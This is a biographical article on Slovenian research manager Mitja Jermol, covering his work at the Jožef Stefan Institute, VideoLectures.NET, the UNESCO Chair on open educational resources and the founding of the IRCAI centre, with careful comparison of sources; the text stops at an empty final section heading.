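# Mitja Jermol: career at the Jožef Stefan Institute, UNESCO Chair and IRCAI

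## From mechanical engineering to knowledge transfer at the Jožef Stefan Institute, 1992–2013

Mitja Jermol is a Slovenian engineer and research manager who works on artificial intelligence and open education in Ljubljana. He heads the Centre for Knowledge Transfer in Information Technologies (CT3) at the Jožef Stefan Institute and has held a UNESCO Chair in open education there since 2014. According to *Mitja Jermol*, Frankfurter Buchmesse's speaker biography for a September 2026 event, he is also deputy director of the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI), which works under UNESCO's auspices.

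The Jožef Stefan Institute (JSI), founded in 1949, is Slovenia's largest research institute. It is a public body that had 1,170 employees at the start of 2022 and works in fields from physics and chemistry to information technology. Open educational resources (OER) are teaching, learning and research materials in the public domain or under an open licence. Under JSI's definition, anyone may adapt and redistribute them at no cost. A UNESCO Chair is a research and teaching programme, led by one named chairholder, that a university or institute runs under an agreement with UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. JSI hosts IRCAI, which is a UNESCO Category 2 centre. Such centres have an agreement with UNESCO but are legally separate from it and rely on their host states for support.

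### Machine tools and schoolbooks

Jermol studied at the Faculty of Mechanical Engineering of the University of Ljubljana, where he took his first degree in 1992 and his master's in 1996. *MSc Mitja Jermol*, his COBISS entry in the Slovenian research register, lists both degrees but no doctorate, and gives his grade as assistant with a master's degree.

Both of his theses were about process planning, which includes deciding which tool to use and how fast and how deep to cut before a part is machined. In *Razvoj CAPP*, Jermol (1992) worked on a software module for choosing tools. Jermol (1996) criticized this type of planning software for running on fixed rules that its users could not inspect. People who tried to change a rule usually got it wrong, because the rules had no clear structure and kept conflicting with one another. He instead built and tested a module that chose the pairing of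 materials and the cutting parameters using knowledge that machine-learning systems had extracted from EXAPT-INFOS, a database on how well different materials can be machined.

He took the same idea to two conferences. The list of his papers at the Jožef Stefan Institute includes one from Portorož in 1996 on turning (the operation in which the workpiece spins against a cutting tool) and one from Budapest in 1997 on analysing machinability. Dunja Mladenić, who later headed the institute's AI laboratory, co-authored the first. He therefore had a link with the people he would later work for at least six years before he took a job there.

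By then his day job had moved from machining to publishing. In 1996 he became head of research and development in the educational publishing division of DZS, a large Slovenian publisher, according to the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Mitja Jermol*, a biography on CT3's website. The division's research covered digital publishing, multimedia and information technology in education. Later biographies describe the job as leading a group for distance education and e-learning.

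*Exploiting Text Mining in Publishing and Education*, by Grobelnik, Mladenic and Jermol, is the best record of what this meant in practice. It describes a project at DZS. They also published under that title at a machine-learning workshop in Sydney in July 2002. Text mining uses statistics and machine learning to find structure in large collections of writing. DZS had several tens of thousands of documents on history, physics and biology, which different editors had prepared in different formats. It wanted its editors and readers to be able to search the collection, and wanted help sorting it by subject.

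Search was difficult because Slovenian words change their endings with their role in the sentence. The word for "book" is *knjiga* as a subject and *knjigo* as an object, and a search engine that only matches letters will treat these as two different words. The team solved this with a lookup table that paired each inflected form with its base form and word type. They also used the table to identify words, such as conjunctions, that were too common to be worth indexing. In addition, they let users search by the historical era a document describes, which general search engines did not offer.

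They sorted the documents with a simple form of clustering. The program splits the collection into two groups, each containing documents with similar vocabulary, and keeps splitting each group in two until it meets a stopping rule. This produces a tree of subjects. Grobelnik and colleagues offered it as a starting point for human editors, which seems appropriate for a method that has no built-in knowledge of the subjects.

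DZS built the prototypes into a set of educational web portals with about 18,000 pages of material, which it sold to more than 70 schools with some 35,000 users. It is unclear how much the text mining contributed to this. The team reported no accuracy figures. They checked the results with the publisher, whose staff believed the prototypes had improved the product, but they conceded that the revenue from text mining was hard to separate out. They also reported that they had trouble persuading the customer, and they advised other researchers to begin by finding or training somebody inside the company who understands the general idea of data mining.

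Jermol looks like exactly such a person, although the paper gives his affiliation as Perenic svetovanje, a firm in Ljubljana, rather than DZS or JSI. He had probably left the publisher before he joined the institute, which his biographies don't mention.

### A virtual enterprise

Part of the money for the DZS work came from Sol-Eu-Net, a European project that ran from 2000 to 2003. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, it aimed to create a "virtual European enterprise" in which companies and laboratories with skills in data mining and decision support would sell their services jointly, forming a new team for each job. Jermol wrote several papers about how to organise this. Jermol, Lavrač and Urbančič (2003) analysed the enterprise and its need for a knowledge map, a shared directory of the partners' tools, expertise and procedures for working together. The three had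 also published on the subject in 2002.

*Trust Modeling for Networked Organizations Using Reputation and Collaboration Estimates* (Lavrač, Ljubič and colleagues, 2007), a later account of the project with Jermol among its six authors, shows why the directory mattered. About a year before Sol-Eu-Net began, four of the partners had tried to form a fixed association in which one of them did all the marketing. That partner wanted the experts on call for urgent jobs, but the experts had their own clients and would not give them up, so the talks failed.

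The funded project brought together twelve partners from seven countries and set up a company to do the marketing, but the quarrel returned in a different form. Lavrač and colleagues explain it with principal–agent theory, which in economics describes one party (the principal) hiring another (the agent) whose abilities and effort it cannot fully observe. Each side thought it was the principal and the other worked for it. Relations improved when the partners let several among them act as brokers, so that nobody depended on a single one. A broker has to know who is good at what to put a team together, and the competence directory was meant to provide that information.

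### CT3 and the European projects

In January 2003 Jermol moved to JSI's Department of Knowledge Technologies. CT3, the centre he leads, connects researchers with people who might use their results, through what the institute calls "educational, promotional and infrastructural activities". Octaedro's *Institut Jozef Stefan*, a page on JSI as a partner in the BRIDGES project, puts the staff at about ten researchers and technicians, who manage international research projects, run training and publicise results. CT3 often does this work as a partner in European-funded consortia of universities and companies.

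Most of this money has come from the framework programmes, the EU's multi-year research funding schemes. FP6 and FP7 covered the years up to 2013, and Horizon 2020 and Horizon Europe followed. According to CT3's biography of Jermol, he represented JSI in four FP6 projects, including ECOLEAD and Tool-East, and sat on the management boards of three FP7 projects, COIN, EURIDICE and ACTIVE. According to the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Projects*, Tool-East (2006–2007) adapted open-source business software for small workshops that make tools and dies, and EURIDICE (2008–2011) concerned an information service for freight, centred on the individual item of cargo and its surroundings. Tool-East's subject was close to the field in which Jermol started.

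ECOLEAD (2004–2008) studied networks of organisations that team up for a job and then disband, so it took up the problem that Sol-Eu-Net had run into. Jermol's research in the project was on trust. *A Decision Support Approach to Trust Modeling in Networked Organizations* (Lavrac, Ljubic and colleagues, 2005) lists him as third of four authors, and the 2007 paper gives the method in full. The test case was Virtuelle Fabrik, a Swiss cluster of 66 mechanical engineering companies. Its broker needed to pick companies that would work well together, but the cluster was too large for everyone to know each other.

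The method needs two numbers. The first is a company's reputation: the average of six marks from 1 to 6, for qualities such as punctuality, reliability and willingness to take risks. The second is the record of collaboration between two companies, from 0 for none to 3 for more than five joint ventures a year. Both are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the trust of company X in company Y is a weighted sum:

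trust(X, Y) = 0.5 × reputation(Y) + 0.5 × collaboration(X, Y)

Suppose Y has an average mark of 4.5, which rescales to 0.7, and works with X on three ventures a year, which scores 2 out of 3, or 0.67. Then X's trust in Y is about 0.68. If X's average mark is only 3, which rescales to 0.4, Y's trust in X is about 0.53. Trust can be lopsided, as one would want, because X and Y have different reputations even though they share the same collaboration score. At a cut-off of 0.6, one of the settings the researchers tried when they drew the network as a graph, only the link representing X's trust in Y would remain.

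With 66 companies there are 4,290 such ordered pairs. The score was zero for 1,299 of them, which Lavrač and colleagues attributed to missing information about some of the companies. This is a weakness, because a broker reading the graph cannot tell a company that others have reason to avoid from one that nobody has described. The evaluation was also weak, because the broker who judged the picture of the cluster to be accurate had supplied both the data and the decision rules. Perhaps the most useful finding was that companies may take offence at seeing themselves drawn as poorly connected, although the drawing may also prompt some of them to become more active.

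Research papers are a fairly small part of Jermol's record. As of November 2025, his register entry showed ten publications in Scopus, a large citation database, with 116 citations in total. Projects are the larger part, but his biographies give different totals. IRCAI's *AI and Circular Economy* credits him with 15 projects in FP6 and FP7. Octaedro gives "more than 20", including Horizon 2020 projects. Frankfurter Buchmesse, in 2026, gives more than 30 that he "led or contributed to", with Horizon Europe also included. These figures need not conflict, because each covers more programmes than the last. But none of the biographies itemises its total, and "contributed to" does not specify how large his role was. CT3's own list has more than 60 projects.

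He also co-founded two companies, Quintelligence and Cycorp RER. CT3's biography calls them small or medium-sized enterprises, and Octaedro calls them spin-outs of the institute. Neither source describes what the companies do or his later role in them.

### VideoLectures.NET

The website VideoLectures.NET made CT3 known outside Slovenia. It publishes free recordings of academic talks from conferences, summer schools and workshops. Most are about computer science, and machine learning is especially well covered. Editors select and classify the talks, and the site often shows the speaker's slides in sync with the video.

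VideoLectures.Net began in September 2000, before Jermol arrived, when the Department of Knowledge Technologies started putting recordings of its weekly Solomon seminars online. Sebastjan Mislej created the project with the backing of Marko Grobelnik, who co-wrote the DZS paper. Culture.si's *VideoLectures.Net* dates the portal itself to 2002, still a year before Jermol joined. IRCAI's biography says that he "operates" the site, which is fair if it means that he heads the centre responsible for it. Other people managed the day-to-day work. In 2013 Marjana Plukavec was head of the service and Davor Orlic was its publication manager.

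The site grew quickly under CT3. Its 10,000th video, in April 2010, was a lecture by the Dalai Lama. By February 2013 it held 14,251 lectures by 10,763 speakers from 761 events, according to the Jožef Stefan Institute's press release *United Nations and UNESCO to award VideoLectures.Net best educational product* (2013). European projects supplied much of the material, since consortia could publish their own talks on the site, and they paid for some of the technology. One of them, transLectures (2011–2014), developed automatic transcription and translation for the lectures. In 2010 the portal's team helped found the Knowledge 4 All Foundation, a London non-profit that works on AI for open education. Jermol has sat on its board of directors.

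VideoLectures.NET won two prizes from the World Summit Award, an international competition for digital content that grew out of the UN's World Summit on the Information Society. World Summit Award's *Videolectures.Net* lists the first, from 2009, in the Learning & Education category, with JSI's Center for Knowledge Transfer as the producer. In 2013, a jury reviewed 200 winners from the previous decade and chose eight "Global Champions", including VideoLectures.NET in e-Science & Technology. Culture.si also lists an award in that category for 2010, but the institute does not claim one, so this is probably the 2013 prize under the wrong year.

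An Austrian non-profit organisation runs the competition behind the 2013 award, within the framework of the UN summit, and its jury chose the winners. The press release makes the prize sound more official by saying that the United Nations and UNESCO gave it, as does the headline of the Slovenian Press Agency's report, *UN Awards Slovenian Free Lectures Portal* (2013), which credits the UN. Still, eight out of 200 is a strong result for a centre of about ten people. According to the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Background*, an account of how the UNESCO Chair came about, the two awards helped open the discussions with UNESCO.

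## The UNESCO Chair in open education, from 2014

Those discussions began in 2014, according to *Top Research Institute Launches UNESCO Department*, a Slovenian Press Agency (STA) report from that November. They covered how the institute could help UNESCO bring educational material to developing countries. On 30 September 2014, UNESCO's Director-General, Irina Bokova, and the institute's director, Jadran Lenarčič, signed an agreement in Paris to set up the UNESCO Chair on Open Technologies for Open Educational Resources and Open Learning, with Jermol as chairholder.

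Besides VideoLectures.NET, the institute could point to OpeningupSlovenia, a national initiative that it had helped to launch five months before the signing.

### OpeningupSlovenia and the 2014 conference

Jermol dated the institute's work on open educational resources to 2001. *New UNESCO Chair on Open Technologies for Open Educational Resources*, from the UNESCO Chair at the Jožef Stefan Institute, quotes him as saying that "we started a national initiative" to steer the country towards open learning, with changes "from infrastructure to legislation".

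According to oerpolicy.eu, a website on open-education policy, OpeningupSlovenia is a framework in which schools, companies, researchers and government discuss problems in digital education, find partners and show their projects to each other. Participation is voluntary, and the initiative is not a law and has no single governing document. The Slovenian Ministry of Education, Science and Sport hoped it would bring change in seven areas, including teaching methods, digital skills, quality control, legal rules and a shared platform for open technology and content.

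A biography from the Jožef Stefan Institute credits Jermol and his team with starting the initiative. But oerpolicy.eu lists Davor Orlič, the publication manager of VideoLectures.NET, as its lead, so a colleague may again have done much of the daily work. The same website dates the official launch to 2015, which looks like a mistake because the ministry presented the initiative in Ljubljana on 23 April 2014.

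The occasion was the tenth annual conference of the OpenCourseWare Consortium, an association of institutions that publish course materials free online. According to its *Call for Papers*, the consortium organised the conference with the Knowledge 4 All Foundation, but RTV Slovenia, the national broadcaster, credited the Jožef Stefan Institute. Jermol chaired the track in which European projects presented their results. He also appeared in the launch debate with the education minister, Jernej Pikalo, and the European Commissioner for education, Androulla Vassiliou, which VideoLectures.NET recorded in *OCWC Global Conference, Ljubljana 2014*. Vassiliou praised Slovenia for adopting a "national strategy", although it was a voluntary framework.

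In "The Dream Machine", one of the initiative's projects, young children describe and sketch a machine they would like to have, and secondary school and university students then try to build it. A primary school in Ljubljana was already working on this in April 2014. CT3 funded a continuing version, MyMachine Slovenia, which by its third cycle had produced 18 prototypes with 27 schools and universities. The project is still going in some form, since IRCAI's *News* includes an exhibition of dream machines in the town of Ajdovščina in June 2026.

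Much larger sums came between 2017 and 2022, when the European Social Fund co-financed six projects on new learning environments, worth €12.58 million in total and involving at least 285 schools. oerpolicy.eu lists them under OpeningupSlovenia. It is hard to know how much they owe to that framework, because it exists partly to showcase projects and would naturally have many listed under it.

### What the Chair set out to do

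The Chair's announcement of the signing gives its holder the title "Dr", which the research register does not support.

The UNESCO Chair at the Jožef Stefan Institute has two tasks, according to its *About* page. One is to develop new ways of using technology for open teaching and learning, with VideoLectures.NET as a base. The other is to apply AI to large data sets to follow trends in how people make and share open resources and what learners get out of them. The Chair also promised a research agenda and a technology roadmap for the field. It started with the institute's existing video library and four FP7 research projects already under way there, including transLectures.

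The Chair presents itself as the only one UNESCO has with this remit. That is probably accurate for the technology, but UNESCO had several other chairs in OER generally. When they held their first international meeting in Banff, Canada, in 2015, the Chair's *News Archives* listed eight chairholders, from Brazil to Tunisia.

The Chair's first project was ExplorEdu, which won funding in a call by the Slovenian education ministry. It was to provide free web services and mobile applications that would automatically find, edit and analyse open teaching materials, lesson plans, research results and education law.

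X5gon, a later Horizon 2020 project under OpeningupSlovenia, is a clearer example of the kind of tool the Chair had in mind. Open teaching materials are spread across many websites, in different languages and formats, and a learner on one site will not see what the others hold. X5gon aimed to join these sites into a single network. Its software analyses each item's subject, models the user, estimates the item's quality and then recommends material from across the network. A student reading a Slovenian text might be referred to an English lecture on the same subject. The system also collects data on how people learn from the material, so it serves both of the Chair's tasks. oerpolicy.eu describes it as partly in place on Slovenian sites, but gives no figures on whether the recommendations helped users.

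### The road to UNESCO's Recommendation

The Chair's most ambitious claim concerns international policy. In 2012 the first World OER Congress produced the Paris OER Declaration, which UNESCO's member states approved unanimously. Slovenia then pushed for further action. In March 2016 its education minister, Maja Makovec Brenčič, opened a two-day meeting of more than 50 experts and delegates at UNESCO's headquarters. UNESCO organised the meeting with her ministry and the Slovenian National Commission for UNESCO, according to Campus Virtual de Salud Pública's *Minister, delegates and experts address strategy on open educational resources* (2016).

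Six regional consultations followed, with 257 participants from 105 countries, according to *2nd World OER Congress + 2017 Ljubljana OER Action Plan* (2017) by Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the best-known open licences. The second World OER Congress then took place in Ljubljana on 18–20 September 2017. Creative Commons counted 30 education ministers and 690 other participants, 140 of them online. The congress adopted the Ljubljana OER Action Plan, which recommended 41 actions. Slovenia's ministry followed up in 2018 by proposing an AI centre to UNESCO, according to the Government of Slovenia's *Signing of the agreement to establish an International AI Research Centre* (2020).

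Accounts of who organised the congress differ. The Jožef Stefan Institute names UNESCO, the ministry and Jermol's Chair as the organisers. Digital Watch's *World Open Educational Resources Congress 2017* names UNESCO and the Slovenian government, in cooperation with the Commonwealth of Learning, an intergovernmental body for distance education. OER World Map's *2nd World OER Congress* lists the Chair as one of several cooperating partners, along with Creative Commons. The last version seems the most likely because it fits both of the others fairly well.

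The plan led to a UNESCO Recommendation, a text that sets standards for governments without binding them as a treaty would. Member states approved the draft by consensus on 28 May 2019, and UNESCO's General Conference adopted it that November. It has five areas of action:

- building people's capacity to create, find, reuse, adapt and share OER;
- developing supportive policy;
- encouraging inclusive and equitable OER of good quality;
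- nurturing models that make OER sustainable;
- international cooperation.

Four of the Recommendation's five areas come almost unchanged from the Ljubljana plan, as summarised in EuChemS's *2nd World Open Educational Resources Congress*. The Recommendation's other area is international cooperation, while the plan's was language and culture. So the congress that the Chair helped to organise shaped the final text.

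According to the *News Archives* of the UNESCO Chair at the Jožef Stefan Institute, by May 2019 Jermol and his team had been working "ceaselessly" on UNESCO's OER Recommendation and had worked with member states to "significantly edit some of the unhelpful definitions". That December, the Chair presented the Recommendation's adoption as the success of a five-year commitment by OpeningupSlovenia. In a March 2023 notice, which Currier (2023) copied in *Open Education Week shines light on implementing UNESCO OER Recommendation best practices*, UNESCO stated more plainly that member states had adopted the Recommendation at the General Conference's 40th session.

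Both can be true, since only member states can adopt such a text and they usually have help writing it. But the Chair did not specify which definitions it had changed, so its claim is difficult to check. Creative Commons also worked on key documents at the congress. The evidence is better for a joint contribution by Slovenia's ministry, national commission and Chair than for one by the Chair alone.

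Member states must report every four years on what they have done. UNESCO's Executive Board compiled the first of these reports for the November 2023 General Conference. It covered 78 countries, well under half of the membership.

### A coalition and a network

To help governments carry out the Recommendation, UNESCO launched the OER Dynamic Coalition, which brings together ministries, national commissions, educational institutions and other bodies. The launch coincided with UNESCO's Mobile Learning Week in March 2020, and the Jožef Stefan Institute published a video in which Jermol explained the coalition's aims. According to the Chair's news posts, the coalition was founded at the 2017 congress, but according to UNESCO's notice it formed after the Recommendation was adopted in 2019. The later date is more plausible because the coalition exists to implement the Recommendation, though the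 idea may have come up at the congress in Ljubljana.

The Chair's practical contribution was an online platform where members could exchange documents and find each other. The Chair signed an agreement with UNESCO in 2022 to build the platform and set it up in 2023. In March 2023 the coalition gained official status at the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on internet policy, according to the forum's *IGF 2023 DC-OER The Transformative Role of OER in Digital Inclusion* (2023).

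The Chair also belongs to a network under UNITWIN, the UNESCO programme that covers both Chairs and groups of universities. The idea for the network came out of a 2022 conference on open education. The UNESCO Chair at Nantes Université (2023) leads the project, and its team applied in March 2023. By 21 March 2024 UNESCO had approved the network, which the Slovenian Chair described as uniting 15 academic institutions. IRCAI's *The Unitwin Network on Open Education* lists 16 names, but these include both IRCAI and its host, the Jožef Stefan Institute, which the Chair may have counted as one.

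The members want to agree a research agenda, help countries with little experience of open education, study how AI could be used in it, and raise money. They will need the money because approval, which lasts four years, brings no funding.

The Chair has published less about itself since then, and the newest post on its news page is the one about the network. But it remains active and took part in a meeting of Slovenia's UNESCO Chairs on 5 March 2026, according to the University of Primorska's *UP hosted the 2nd meeting of Slovenian UNESCO Chairs* (2026). By then the Jožef Stefan Institute had a second Chair, on the ethics of AI and education. Frankfurter Buchmesse still listed Jermol as holder of the original Chair in September 2026.

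### Open Education for a Better World

The Chair's longest-running activity is a mentoring programme, Open Education for a Better World (OE4BW). According to the Chair's *OE4BW Mentoring Programme 2017-2018*, Jermol designed it with Tanja Urbančič, then a dean at the University of Nova Gorica. The two had worked together on Sol-Eu-Net's knowledge map about fifteen years earlier. OE4BW is built on a similar idea, connecting people who need expertise with people who have it.

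A project begins with an application from a "developer", someone who wants to make an educational resource. The resource must address at least one of the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals, such as ending poverty or good education. It can be new, or it can improve, translate or add materials to an existing resource. The organisers judge applications on their fit with the goals, their social impact, how developed the idea is and whether the applicant can complete it, according to New European Bauhaus Prizes' *Open Education for a Better World*, the programme's entry for a European prize.

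Open Education for Better World's *Get to know the application process* gives the steps for the 2022–23 round. Applicants first had to complete a free online course of about ten hours. In December the organisers matched successful applicants with volunteer mentors. Each developer and mentor worked together online until March. The developer set the direction, and the mentor helped them find their own solutions. In April the developers presented their progress to their "hub", a group of projects on a common theme. The organisers selected some developers to continue, and these presented their finished work in early summer at Eduscope, the closing event in Vipava. Hub coordinators then reviewed the projects. Each approved project received a certificate, an OE4BW label and a place on the programme's website.

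Developers choose their own format and platform, but the result must be public and carry an open licence. Past projects include booklets for midwifery students in places with few resources, a course on writing plays for children and a Slovenian translation of the interface of the climate simulator En-Roads.

Participation is free and nobody is paid, but the programme has grown. The Jožef Stefan Institute reported 82 developers for 2020, and IRCAI's *Advancing Open Education* (2025) reported 160 for the eighth round. The organisers chose these 160 from 125 applications, many of which presumably came from teams.

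| Round | Projects | Developers | Mentors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 14 | 14 | 40 | UNESCO Chair at the Jožef Stefan Institute |
| 2020 | – | 82 | – | Jožef Stefan Institute |
| 2022 | 62 | 92 | 87 | UNESCO Chair at the Jožef Stefan Institute |
| 2023 | 70 | 92 | 85 | UNESCO Chair at the Jožef Stefan Institute |
| 2025 | 92 | 160 | 90 | IRCAI |

The number of mentors has barely changed since 2022, while the number of projects has grown by about half. The ratio fell from nearly three mentors per project in the first round to slightly less than one by 2025.

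The running totals of projects are inconsistent, because the later one is lower. In April 2025 IRCAI reported more than 450 projects and 537 participants for the rounds before that year's. In October 2026 the schedule of an open-education conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts, listed 420 projects, 607 participants and 53 countries after eight years (OEGlobal, 2026). IRCAI may have counted every project the organisers accepted, while the later total may include only those that developers finished. The lower figure fits better with the 262 completed projects that the programme itself reported in late 2022.

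These figures count the people making resources, so they give little indication of how many people learn from them. According to the prize entry, up to a hundred online learners had tested many of the early resources. The programme has some outside recognition, as UNESCO's 2023 report on the Recommendation mentions it under capacity building. In *Open Education for a Better World Mentoring Programme in the UNESCO Report*, the Chair noted with pleasure that the report names few institutions.

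Funding is the main concern for OE4BW. According to OEGlobal, Jermol's Chair and the Slovenian National Commission for UNESCO have mostly sustained the programme, and its growth raises "serious questions on its future sustainability". The organisers had already devoted a session to the problem in November 2025, at OERcamp's *Open for the SDGs! Best practices from the OE4BW network* (2025). This is awkward for a programme that promotes the Recommendation, which asks governments to find sustainable models for this kind of work.

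Werner Westermann, a Chilean educator who coordinates one of the hubs, led the October 2026 session on what to do next. The proposals included a strategy up to 2030 and a way of earning revenue. OE4BW is now part of IRCAI, so it must pay more attention to AI, and Westermann suggested doing this by focusing on educational needs such as teacher training.

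## Setting up IRCAI, 2016–2021

IRCAI, the AI research centre that OE4BW now belongs to, grew out of the same cooperation with UNESCO on open education, but Jermol dates the idea to 2000, well before that cooperation began. In *International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence in Ljubljana*, a government article on GOV.SI, he recalled "four enthusiasts" who wanted to bring researchers to Slovenia through an international centre instead of watching them leave. He did not name the other three. Jermol had not yet joined the Jožef Stefan Institute in 2000, although Sol-Eu-Net, the project on which he worked with its researchers, began that year.

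### Who proposed the centre

According to Jermol, UNESCO proposed a Slovenian centre in 2016, partly because the work on open educational resources had gone well. In the official accounts, which start later, the proposal came from Slovenia. Slovenia's education ministry adopted its proposal in May 2018, according to the Council of the European Union's *International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence under the auspices of UNESCO* (2019), a note in which Slovenia asked other EU countries for support. UNESCO (2019) also treated the centre as a Slovenian proposal.

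Both versions could be true. If UNESCO officials suggested a centre informally in 2016, documents that begin with the formal application would not show it. The 2016 date depends on Jermol's account. The article that quotes him also describes Slovenian scientists and the ministry as having embraced "UNESCO's idea". Gašper Hrastelj, who worked in the ministry's UNESCO office, said only that the cooperation on open education "eventually led to talks".

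### From application to launch

UNESCO's management responded favourably in November 2018 and asked for a more detailed plan. It sent a technical mission in January 2019 to judge whether the centre was feasible, and its Executive Board backed the proposal in April. The General Conference approved it in November with all 193 member states in favour, at the same session that adopted the OER Recommendation. The Government of Slovenia dates the decision to 26 November, but the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Ljubljana seat of UNESCO-sponsored global AI research centre* gives Monday the 25th. The earlier date is probably right, since GOV.SI's *UNESCO-backed AI research centre to be built in Slovenia* also puts the decision on a Monday.

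Jernej Pikalo, education minister in Slovenia's outgoing government, and Moez Chakchouk, UNESCO's Assistant Director-General for Communication and Information, signed the founding agreement in Paris on 5 March 2020. The centre had not yet done any scientific work. Pikalo called it the greatest achievement of Slovenian science, according to GOV.SI's *Hosting UNESCO's Artificial Intelligence Centre the greatest achievement of Slovenian science*.

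The National Assembly ratified the agreement on 9 July 2020. The vote was 81 to 0, according to The Slovenia's *UNESCO opens Artificial Intelligence center in Ljubljana*. In November, IRCAI (2020) announced that the agreement had come into force on 1 October, when the government received UNESCO's notice that all the formalities were complete. In April, a month after the signing, GOV.SI's *International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence in full swing* had already described the centre as "fully operational".

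The pandemic delayed the public launch until 29–30 March 2021 and moved it online. Slovenia's president, Borut Pahor, and UNESCO's Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, spoke. IRCAI (2021) wrote that 1,083 registered participants from 123 countries "attended", though some people who register for an online event usually don't turn up. About two thirds of the registrants (712) were from Europe and North America, and 134 were from African states, although AI in Africa was one of the main subjects.

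GOV.SI's *The launch event of IRCAI* gives only "more than 50 countries". The government may have reused its forecast, because the same figure appears in GOV.SI's *IRCAI official launch as a virtual conference* (2021), published three days before the event.

IRCAI used the launch to seek partners for ten projects, including an academic journal, an international AI Olympiad, a help desk for governments and "social impact bonds" to finance AI companies that come out of research. It also announced a list of the 100 most promising AI projects serving the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

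### What the agreement created

Slovenia's official gazette, Uradni list, printed the full agreement in *Zakon o ratifikaciji Sporazuma med Vlado Republike Slovenije in Organizacijo Združenih narodov* (2020). Like any Category 2 centre, IRCAI is legally separate from UNESCO, which accepts no liability for the centre's actions. Slovenia must give the centre enough autonomy to do its work and the legal capacity to sign contracts, go to court and own property.

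A governing board oversees the centre. It has up to nine members:

- one each from the Slovenian government, the Slovenian National Commission for UNESCO and the Jožef Stefan Institute;
- two from Slovenian universities;
- one representing UNESCO's Director-General;
- up to three from other member states that have joined the centre's work and want a seat.

Slovenian bodies therefore always hold a majority, with five seats. The board must meet at least once a year. It approves the centre's programmes, annual work plan and staffing, and examines the director's reports and the audits of the accounts.

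Slovenia also funds the centre. The government must provide "all the resources" that the centre needs for its administration and proper functioning, including premises and administrative staff, and the money goes through a funding arrangement with the Jožef Stefan Institute. But The Slovenia Times' *Artificial intelligence research centre kicking into action* reported in March 2020 that the government would pay only part of the costs and that the centre would have to find the rest, and IRCAI itself wrote that November that the state funded it "partially". The most likely explanation is that the state covers the basic running costs and the centre has to win money for its projects, as CT3 does.

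UNESCO "may" lend experts, exchange staff with the centre or, exceptionally, second its own people, but only within its existing budget, and it does not have to contribute anything. The centre is guaranteed the right to put "under the auspices of UNESCO" after its name and to use the logo. For a small centre that wants to talk to governments, this is probably more useful than an occasional visiting expert.

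In return, the centre must contribute to UNESCO's programme. It must assess its own contribution every two years, and UNESCO may evaluate it at any time. UNESCO must also evaluate the centre before a renewal, and Slovenia or the centre pays for that evaluation. The agreement ran for six years from October 2020, and either side could end it with 30 days' notice. UNESCO has since extended the centre's status.

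### Who founded it

The Slovenian government formally founded IRCAI, and Jožef Stefan Institute's *International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence under the Auspices of UNESCO* names no other founder. Other sources use the word more loosely. The government article that quotes Jermol calls Hrastelj "founder of the centre" and Jermol "one of the key players" in setting it up. OECD's *Marko Grobelnik*, a speaker biography, says Grobelnik "cofounded" it.

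Jermol has about as good a claim to be called a founder of IRCAI as Hrastelj and Grobelnik. The best evidence is Slovenia's October 2019 note to the EU Council, in which Slovenia planned to create IRCAI by "transferring" CT3, the centre Jermol led, into it. CT3 still exists and Jermol still heads it, so the transfer did not happen in full. But IRCAI's *Team* page traces the new centre's mission partly to the joint work of CT3 and the institute's AI department, including VideoLectures.NET. Jermol and Grobelnik also presented IRCAI to the press on 10 March 2020, as STA's *Artificial intelligence research centre kicking into action* shows. A PR Newswire release on the appointment of a policy adviser lists Jermol as a member of IRCAI's management.

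Others ran the new centre, though. Its director was John Shawe-Taylor, a machine-learning professor at University College London, and its chief operations officer was Davor Orlič, who had worked on VideoLectures.NET and OpeningupSlovenia. Grobelnik became chief technical officer. IRCAI (2021) named Shawe-Taylor and Orlič in its slides inviting partners to the launch and listed Hrastelj as a contact, but did not mention Jermol.

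Jermol does not appear in the launch programme that IRCAI published either. The centre had five expert committees, each on one area where AI might be useful, and the chairs of four gave talks. The exception was the committee on AI and the circular economy (an economy that reuses materials instead of discarding them), which Jermol chairs.

It is therefore fair to call Jermol a co-founder if the term means one of several people who helped start the centre. It would be misleading if it implied that he was formally a founder or that he led the centre once it opened. The evidence for his role is strongest for the years before the signing, when the plan depended on CT3 and on the relationship with UNESCO that his Chair had helped to build.

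### What Jermol said it was for

Jermol told the press in March 2020 that the centre's work would have two "pillars": research on AI in its wider social setting and research on how AI could help with global problems. "This is not only about technology," he said. In the government article he said that the centre would extend into the social sciences and that he hoped it would combine Slovenian and foreign expertise. He called the centre "a highway to the global world" for Slovenia.

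The centre was also meant to help governments and others draft guidelines and action plans on AI. In the press release, Jermol said policy and regulation were among its "main research and support activities".

These aims match the first three of the eight objectives in the agreement: research, open solutions for the Sustainable Development Goals, and policy support for member states. In his reported remarks from that spring, Jermol said less about the other five, which include training, public understanding of AI, removing gender bias and helping AI develop in Africa. He also said that foreign companies had shown interest in the centre and that Slovenian companies would benefit from it.

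The earliest activities were more technical. By April 2020 the government credited the centre with building a service to monitor the spread of the coronavirus within a week, and with helping to develop the AI Policy Observatory of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The centre developed the observatory with the Jožef Stefan Institute's AI laboratory, but the OECD names only the laboratory as its core technical partner. The two bodies are hard to separate at this stage because they shared people and the centre had existed for only a month.

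### The Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

IRCAI's first substantial policy work was for UNESCO, which was preparing a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding text like the one on OER. UNESCO collected comments on the draft through six regional consultations. IRCAI organised the one for Eastern Europe, held online on 27–29 July 2020, where 74 experts from 25 countries proposed changes to the draft. UNESCO then asked IRCAI to analyse the results of all six consultations, and Neil Butcher, an affiliate of the centre, presented the analysis at the launch. UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation in November 2021.

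At the launch, Azoulay said IRCAI had played an important role in the drafting and thanked the team for leading the regional consultation. IRCAI's *AI and Ethics* describes a more modest role, in which the centre hosted one consultation, wrote the report on it and helped to synthesise the feedback from the others. This account is fairly easy to check because it is specific and the consultation has dates and attendance figures, but it does not show how much of the final text came from Ljubljana. A synthesis can influence a draft through what it emphasises, but UNESCO and its member states decided what to keep.

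The consultation took place two months before the agreement came into force, so UNESCO was relying on the centre before it formally existed. Jermol's part in this work is unclear, because the accounts credit the IRCAI team and name Butcher but not him.

### The plan for independence

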